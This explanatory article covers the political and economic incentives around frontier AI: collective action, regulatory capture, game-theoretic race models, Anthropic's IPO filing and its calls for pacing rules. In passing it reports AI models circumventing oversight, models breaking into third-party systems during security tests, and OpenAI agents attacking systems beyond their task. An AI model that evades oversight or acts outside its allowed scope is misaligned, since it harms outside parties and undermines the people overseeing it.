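# Political incentives of companies and governments in the development of advanced AI

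## Who decides about advanced AI, and what do they stand to gain or lose?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence from the level of today's strongest models up to systems that would exceed human experts in most fields. A fairly small number of companies build it. Governments buy it, fund it and set limits on it, and most other people live with the results. Political incentives are the gains and losses that lead each group to speed up the technology, attach conditions to it or try to stop it.

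Companies build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to universities. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50 and China 30. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so these counts give only a rough picture of who leads. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, notes that several US developers openly aim for systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks.

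Decisions about advanced AI include whether to train a stronger model, when to release it, whether an army may use it, how fast the field should move, and who shares in the gains. Different people make these decisions, and nobody is really in charge of some of them.

Companies make most of the decisions about training and releasing advanced AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which US companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation is voluntary, and officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Military use requires both a government that wants to buy and a company that is willing to sell. The US defence department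 has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million (Patell and Guest).

No one controls the overall speed of AI development. A company can slow itself down, but it can't slow its competitors, and race models in game theory start from that problem. It is also unsettled how the gains will be shared. The political scientist Allan Dafoe writes in *AI Governance* that most economists expect AI to create enough benefit to make everyone better off. That means the winners could afford to compensate the losers, but someone would still have to make them do it.

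Other actors can also influence the development of advanced AI. LawAI's *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the research, lists chip suppliers, standard-setting bodies, international organisations and the media among them. Some have a lot of influence. For example, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Promoting, restraining and resisting

Promoting AI means speeding it up or removing obstacles to it. Restraining it means attaching conditions or limits, and resisting it means trying to stop or delay it. Restraint and resistance differ in degree. A 30-day review is restraint, but a review lasting ten years would be resistance.

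One government can promote, restrain and resist AI development in the same year without contradicting itself. The US administration buys AI for its military and asks American companies for an early look at new models, while also working to hold back China's models. It had already banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that extends the restrictions to rented computing power. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences. Dafoe classes AI among the strategic technologies, on which military and national power depend. A state that sees AI this way wants to strengthen its own AI while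 limiting its rival's.

China's government also supports its own AI industry financially. Government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. This money is not included in the Stanford figures reported by Quartz, which show private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

Different parts of a government can disagree about AI. US federal policy moved towards deregulation while, according to Stanford HAI, state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. Export controls also divided the president's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Any claim that a state or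 company favours AI should therefore specify whose AI and which decision are involved.

### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a large group with a common interest often fails to act on it. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) summarises the argument. If a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth of the benefit of any effort and has almost no chance of changing the outcome, so a self-interested member does nothing. In an industry of two large firms, each gets half of whatever its lobbying wins, which can be reason enough to lobby alone.

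Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose that a looser AI rule is worth $1 billion to five companies, or $200 million each, and that it costs 100 million people $15 each. The public loses $1.5 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. A lobbying campaign on either side costs $50 million. Any one company could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $150 million, but no citizen will spend $50 million to save $15. In general, a member of a group of *n* people or companies with equal stakes will act alone only if *B/n > C*, where *B* is the group's total stake and *C* is the cost of acting. If the public's total loss stayed at $1.5 billion, it would have to be split among fewer than 30 people before any of them would gain by paying for the campaign alone.

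Economists call the companies' stake a concentrated interest and the public's a diffuse one. Large groups do sometimes organise, which Olson attributes to selective incentives that reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. Some trade unions make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Established and well-paid groups find such incentives more easily, and Olson observes that the unemployed are not organised for collective action anywhere. If he is right, people who fear losing their jobs to AI can organise more easily while they are still employed.

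Some members of a group also have more at stake than others. The member with the most to gain may pay for everything while the rest benefit without paying, which Olson calls the exploitation of the great by the small. One very large AI company might therefore fund lobbying that benefits the whole industry.

Olson's argument is better as a guide to who can organise more easily than as a forecast that the public will always lose. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that other scholars came to call it the "zero contribution thesis". In that bare form it is too strong, because people do vote, march and give money to causes even when they will never get back what they put in.

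### How an industry can come to own its rules

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that so much regulation seems to suit the regulated because an industry with enough political strength can obtain it much as a customer obtains a good. Political parties need votes and resources, which the industry can supply. A legislator who turns down ten industries will face ten determined opponents at the next election, and can't count on thanks from voters who each had only a little at stake in matters they never heard about.

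In Stigler's account, an industry most wants the state to protect it from newcomers. His example was the US system of quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as well. The quotas spared existing refiners from having to share the benefit with newcomers, as they would have had to with a subsidy. If ten refiners split $2.5 billion, each gets $250 million, but if the money then attracts fifteen more refiners, each share falls to $100 million.

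Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase doesn't appear in Stigler's article. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on comparing AI policies, lists ways it can happen without bribes: regulators know less than the firms do, staff move between the two, and companies help set the agenda. All of these seem likely in AI, where few people outside the leading companies have trained a leading model.

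An older industry can also use regulation against the technology that threatens it. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, every US state regulated truck sizes and weights. In Texas and Louisiana, trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, could carry at most 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served only one could carry 14,000. Stigler found that weight limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, where railways relied on long hauls that trucks could not yet threaten, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

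That is decent evidence that interests shape rules, but it falls well short of proving that industry always gets its way. Stigler's other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results he called "not robust". An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication from the University of Chicago, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Big firms don't get all the benefits either. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received the largest allowances relative to their size.

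Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder reading, that a rule can protect the public and favour large firms at once. US drug approval keeps unsafe medicines off the market but imposes costs that established companies bear far more easily than small innovators. A compulsory safety test for AI could work the same way. If it cost every developer $20 million, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the test, and one with $40 million in sales would spend half. The test might still catch dangerous models. Whether it does is a separate question from which companies it shuts out, though people who argue about AI regulation often treat the answer to one as settling the other.

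### Who answers to whom

Organised interests would have less influence if officials had to answer for every favour. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, the political scientist James Fearon (2012) says that A is accountable to B if both understand that A must act on B's behalf, and if B can reward or punish A for how well A does it. Economists call B the principal and A the agent. Elected politicians are the agents of voters, a chief executive is the agent of a board, and the board is the agent of the stockholders.

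*Political Agency* (Acemoglu, 2017), a set of lecture notes, presents the simplest model of elections, in which voters control politicians by removing those who perform badly. The threat of removal works only if voters find out about the bad performance. Suppose an official values another term at $1 million, and going easy on an AI company would bring campaign help and a later job worth $300,000. If voters have a 10% chance of noticing and removing the official, the expected loss is $100,000, so the official gains by doing the favour. At a 50% chance, the expected loss rises to $500,000, which is more than the favour is worth. The official stays loyal when *pV > b*, where *p* is the chance of detection and removal, *V* is the value of office and *b* is the value of the favour. In this example, *p* must be above 30%.

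Secrecy lowers *p*. The White House finished its framework for testing new models in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Voters can hardly punish officials for a bad framework or reward them for a good one if they can't read it.

Fearon adds that an official may have several principals who want different things, including courts and other elected officials. Fearon also doubts that voters can achieve much by punishing politicians, since voters see so little of what politicians do, and thinks elections make more sense as a way to choose good politicians.

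AI companies lengthen the chain between voters and decisions about advanced AI, because nobody at OpenAI or Google answers directly to voters. Voters have a say in training or releasing a model only through officials who have legal power over the company, and the June 2026 order gave US officials no such power over a launch. Even an official perfectly loyal to voters could only have tried to persuade the company.

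### Telling incentives from beliefs

An organisation's incentives are what it stands to gain or lose under each choice. They are distinct from its leaders' beliefs, and what the leaders say in public may differ from both. A chief executive may sincerely think that AI could end in catastrophe and still run a company whose investors, staff and competitors all push it to release the next model. A more optimistic successor would face the same pressure. Leaders' beliefs matter most where incentives leave them room to choose, for instance where a founder can overrule the shareholders.

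What people do at some sacrifice to themselves is better evidence than what they say. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a statement or action a costly signal if the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for failing to follow through. A company can publicly promise to test its models or sink money into testing facilities. It can also accept checks that will burden it year after year, or pay up front for models that are easier to interpret and hope to recover the expense later.

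A public promise is the weakest of these, because a company can break it without consequence unless somebody checks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments that companies began making in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no items, then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security without publicizing it, and a few barely develop models. The scores may therefore understate what companies did, but outsiders still learn little about a company from a promise they can't verify.

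Spending is harder to fake than public statements, but it is better evidence of priorities than of beliefs. A company that warns of disaster while spending billions on data centres may be insincere, or it may believe the warning but think a less careful rival would build the same thing anyway.

A company's position on a rule can help distinguish conviction from self-interest, but this depends on how much the rule would cost the company relative to its rivals. Compulsory testing, for example, can benefit a large developer that asks for it if the same test would take half of a small competitor's revenue. Support for a rule that falls hardest on the company itself is much stronger evidence of conviction.

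Even when an actor makes a real sacrifice to show good intentions, that evidence can become unreliable over time. Patell and Guest, writing about states, describe two ways this can happen. First, power can shift. A sum that looks like a serious sacrifice today may be trivial to whoever controls far stronger AI, so an aggressive actor could behave well now and wait. Second, intentions can change, either because new people take charge or because the existing leaders want different things once they can get more. Both problems apply equally to a company that promises to share gains it has not yet made.

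## Why do AI companies race ahead while warning of the danger?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus it had to publish beforehand shows how a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models, earns and spends its money. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

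Of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year, $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to ABC News's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company's future bills matter more. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than its entire third-quarter revenue. In a version of the prospectus that leaked in September, the compute bill was $518 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026).

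Commitments of this size make it expensive to slow down. Mills notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic slowed down and customers left for a better model, it would lose revenue and still owe those payments. Anthropic isn't close to running out of money, though. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand before the listing. The listing then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

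Investors have also paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That is about 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, a price that would be hard to justify if the company didn't plan to grow.

The prospectus Anthropic made public in October contains 69,800 words on risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models are getting better at circumventing oversight, and that their capabilities may improve faster than its safety measures. It also acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models.

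A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe, because a company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given similar warnings elsewhere and puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

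In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, but the imbalance matters economically because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. Insurance may not compensate them, since Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

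### What public-benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may consider, alongside profit, the people affected by the company's conduct and its charter mission of building advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Directors therefore can't claim that the law requires them to maximise profit. But the legal form doesn't specify how much profit they should give up for safety, and it gives people outside the company no vote.

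Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds its own special share. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the founders hold another class of shares and that the public can buy only one of the five classes. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before Anthropic published its final share structure, that a large enough majority of investors could also end the Trust.

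Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to speed up, and its founders have more freedom than most chief executives to act on their beliefs. But they don't intend to use that freedom to slow down alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI. A board that cared only about the mission would face the same rivals, so the company's legal form can't fully explain why it races. Game theorists have tried to work out when such rivalry forces companies to race.

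### When slowing down pays

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. In the model, developers each make a single decision about safety, and the wish to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

In an example with invented numbers, two equally matched developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth $50 billion. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival wins 90% of the time, but one in five of its wins ends in a disaster that destroys the prize. Cutting corners is still worth $72 billion, so each developer is tempted to do it. If both cut corners, each can expect only $40 billion. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that stays careful while its rival cuts corners can expect only $10 billion.

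Real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at a rate called the hazard, permanently ending both firms' profits.

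Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profits in proportion to *e^(αA − βB)*. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*, and development costs nothing.

The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ* whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose two tied firms start exactly on it:

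- If both race, profits grow at *α − β* a year. Allowing for discounting and the chance of disaster, each firm's future is worth *1/(r − (α − β) + λ)* times its current yearly profit.
- If both pace, they move at speed *g* alongside the threshold. Profits grow more slowly, at *g(α − β)*, but the hazard disappears, and each firm's future is worth *1/(r − g(α − β))* times its current profit.

Both firms gain from pacing rather than racing when the hazard *λ* is greater than *(1 − g)(α − β)*. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year. If *r* is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.15, pacing is worth five times current profits and racing is worth four times.

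A joint gain isn't enough to make the firms pace, because neither controls the other. A leader on the safety threshold, just ahead of a rival that will race no matter what, can avoid the hazard for a short while by pacing, but it ends up permanently less capable than it would have been. It loses *(1 − g)α* per year of pacing, or 0.25 in the example. This loss is larger than in the joint case because the rival doesn't slow down in return. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs determine which behaviour can be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

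| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below *(1 − g)(α − β)* | Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above *(1 − g)α* | Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows as frontier AI gets further ahead of safety, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing one.

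A chief executive can therefore be frightened of AI and still find it profitable to race. The top of Amodei's range is a 25% risk. Spread evenly over five years, that is a hazard of about 0.06 a year, and with the example's numbers, racing is the only equilibrium. Over two years the hazard is about 0.14 a year, and the firms could end up either racing or pacing. If the whole risk falls within one year, the hazard is about 0.29 and the firms pace. The values of *α*, *β* and *g* are invented, so the results don't show where Anthropic really stands, but the timing of the danger matters as much as its size.

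Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if they both paced, and each will pace if it trusts the other to do the same. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to stop a profit-maximising firm from slowing down first.

"Only pacing" also depends on how far ahead firms already are, because those far past the safety threshold may not pause. A pause leaves existing models dangerous and brings no growth. With a hazard of 0.15 and *r* of 0.3, two tied firms would wait for safety to catch up only if it took less than about a year. If frontier AI is already several years ahead of safety research, even firms that would have willingly stayed level with that research might keep racing.

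Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the pace of safety research give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.1.

### Hidden progress

The firms in the basic model can see each other's capabilities. Real companies use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the lead is too large to close.

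If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. In the worked example with *r* = 0.3, the longest tolerable lag is about 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15 and about eight months at 0.12.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag before rivals notice a speed-up by letting independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. Anthropic's willingness to accept evaluators is therefore more useful than it may look, because pacing depends on quick detection. The problem may also be growing, because a company can hide a bigger lead in the same number of months if models improve faster. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the point at which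 AI dramatically accelerates its own progress.

### How much faster competition makes the labs

Fudenberg and Koh show when firms will race, but not how much time a race saves or how much danger it adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Gan tries to estimate both for three labs. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

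In the main scenario, three racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a rule set the same research share for every lab, at the level best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. That share would be only 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. Progress would continue mainly because total computing power doubles every six months.

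Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard is enough, because waiting only postpones the payoff by a month. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points.

Part of the reason is the hazard externality, the share of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab doesn't count. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so the hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay triples from 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points, because a lab that delays loses some of its chance of winning to its rivals. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least *Nr + κ(N − 1)π* of hazard, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly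 discount rate, *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. In Gan's scenario this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%.

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's level. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and the contest then explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take bigger risks for the same prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's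 share is 44% and the hazard externality matters more.

Even the common rule counts only the labs' own losses, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best speed for society.

These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose *κ* to produce that share. This choice partly explains why the contest plays such a large role.

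The method fails if the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no value of *κ* then makes labs race at the assumed rate. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk from development at full speed should be higher than such general estimates. The results also require that waiting makes AI safer. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

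### What would and wouldn't slow the race

If one of Gan's three labs cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule. That drop of 18 percentage points would be a very large gain for the public, but by Gan's formula, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to just over 1%. A company that expects this has little reason to go first, even if its warnings are sincere.

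Open source would do much better if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. All the labs would also share a single frontier, so each would bear the full danger of pushing it forward. They would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Releasing a finished model for anyone to download falls well short of this, because real releases come late and leave out private research. They also reach foreign competitors.

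Safety audits do not remove the incentive to race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan models an optimistic case in which audits lead every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger drop than when one lab almost stops. Audits could therefore be well worthwhile even if they don't slow anyone down. If the labs devoted the same share to safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

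The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, they put more of it towards speed. Gan gets a similar result when each lab keeps its own computing power. Labs put 11% of it into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. These figures assume that extra labs divide up a given amount of danger. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

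If these results are right, today's leading companies have a safety argument for keeping newcomers out. Stigler's theory predicts that they would want to do so anyway, so the argument deserves some suspicion when they make it.

### What the models leave out

Gan assumes that rivals agree about the danger, and so do Fudenberg and Koh. Real companies disagree, and the least worried one can set the pace for the rest. Suppose one firm in the worked example believes the hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.3. The first firm races, and if the two are tied, the second can't make the frontier any safer by pausing. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals has a further reason to race, since it thinks the world is safer if it wins. These disagreements probably make racing more likely than it is in the models.

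Concern for other people gives AI companies a reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, but the two note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the losses to society. Leaders who fear for their own families, or for humanity, might accept an unprofitable slowdown.

Models of the race also leave out employees. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). A colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10% (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). If a company can't easily replace the people who leave, their objections make racing less attractive. But employees who own shares also gain when the company moves fast, and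 those who resign leave a less worried workforce behind. Staff may also be losing leverage, since Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research.

Concern for reputation probably restrains companies a little. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that it would list public hostility to AI as a key risk to the business. Customers and voters can punish a company for harm they can see, such as the incidents Anthropic disclosed in which four of its models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. They can't do much about a catastrophe before it happens, and afterwards it may be too late. Concern for reputation should therefore make companies more careful about frequent, visible failures than about rare, disastrous ones. It can also push them to move faster, since customers and investors notice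 which company has the best model.

Foreign competitors weaken the case for restraint. If a rule bound every American lab but no Chinese one, the American labs would still fear losing, but to Chinese labs instead of each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China as well as between companies. If so, hidden progress is likely to be an even bigger obstacle to restraint between the two countries, because neither government can count on having outside evaluators in the other country's labs.

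## Why do some AI companies ask to be regulated?

A company that would fall behind its competitors if it slowed down alone can still ask the government to slow everyone down. Anthropic has asked for this, and OpenAI has at times asked for something similar. Critics suspect that both companies want rules that would mainly help themselves.

### From inspectors to speed limits

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three OpenAI leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international authority modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Smaller projects would need no licences or audits. They also raised the idea of an agreed yearly limit on how much frontier AI could improve.

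OpenAI's proposal to Congress three years later was milder, as the line-by-line commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) shows. The blueprint, dated 2 June 2026, would require a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate frontier models before release. But the center couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Federal law would adopt the common parts of three state laws on frontier AI and override the states.

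Eight days later, Anthropic asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its safety tests. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei explained the change by saying that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten cybersecurity.

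Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wanted independent evaluators inside every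 frontier company, then limits on speed agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Amodei made his most demanding proposals on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block a model's training as well as its release. A company that trained a much stronger model would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead.

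### What each motive would predict

Several motives could produce these requests. They differ in what else they would lead a company to do.

| Motive | What the company would ask for | How it would behave |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Rules that bind it as tightly as anyone else | Accepts losses alone, and asks for the same things in private |
| Escape from the race | Limits on all rivals at once, with checks to catch cheating | Makes small sacrifices until rivals must follow |
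| Raising rivals' costs | Fixed costs that small firms struggle to pay, and limits on open weights | Changes little about its own plans |
| Heading off harsher rules | A mild national law that overrides state laws | Lobbies hardest when strict laws look likely |
| Winning customers or investors | Few specific duties, with dramatic warnings about AI's power | Times its warnings to contracts and share sales |

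Race models would predict that companies in a prisoner's dilemma, where none wants to slow down first, ask for regulation to escape the race. Competition law generally stops them from solving the problem by agreeing among themselves to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He also says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to describing the way out of the dilemma.

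A company can have more than one of these motives. Its leaders may fear AI and also be pleased that the rules they want would burden a competitor.

### What the companies gave up

Anthropic has taken some costly steps without waiting for a law. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior people on capabilities. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on stronger ones.

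*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. The benefit to safety may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who wants a full pause, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

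Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

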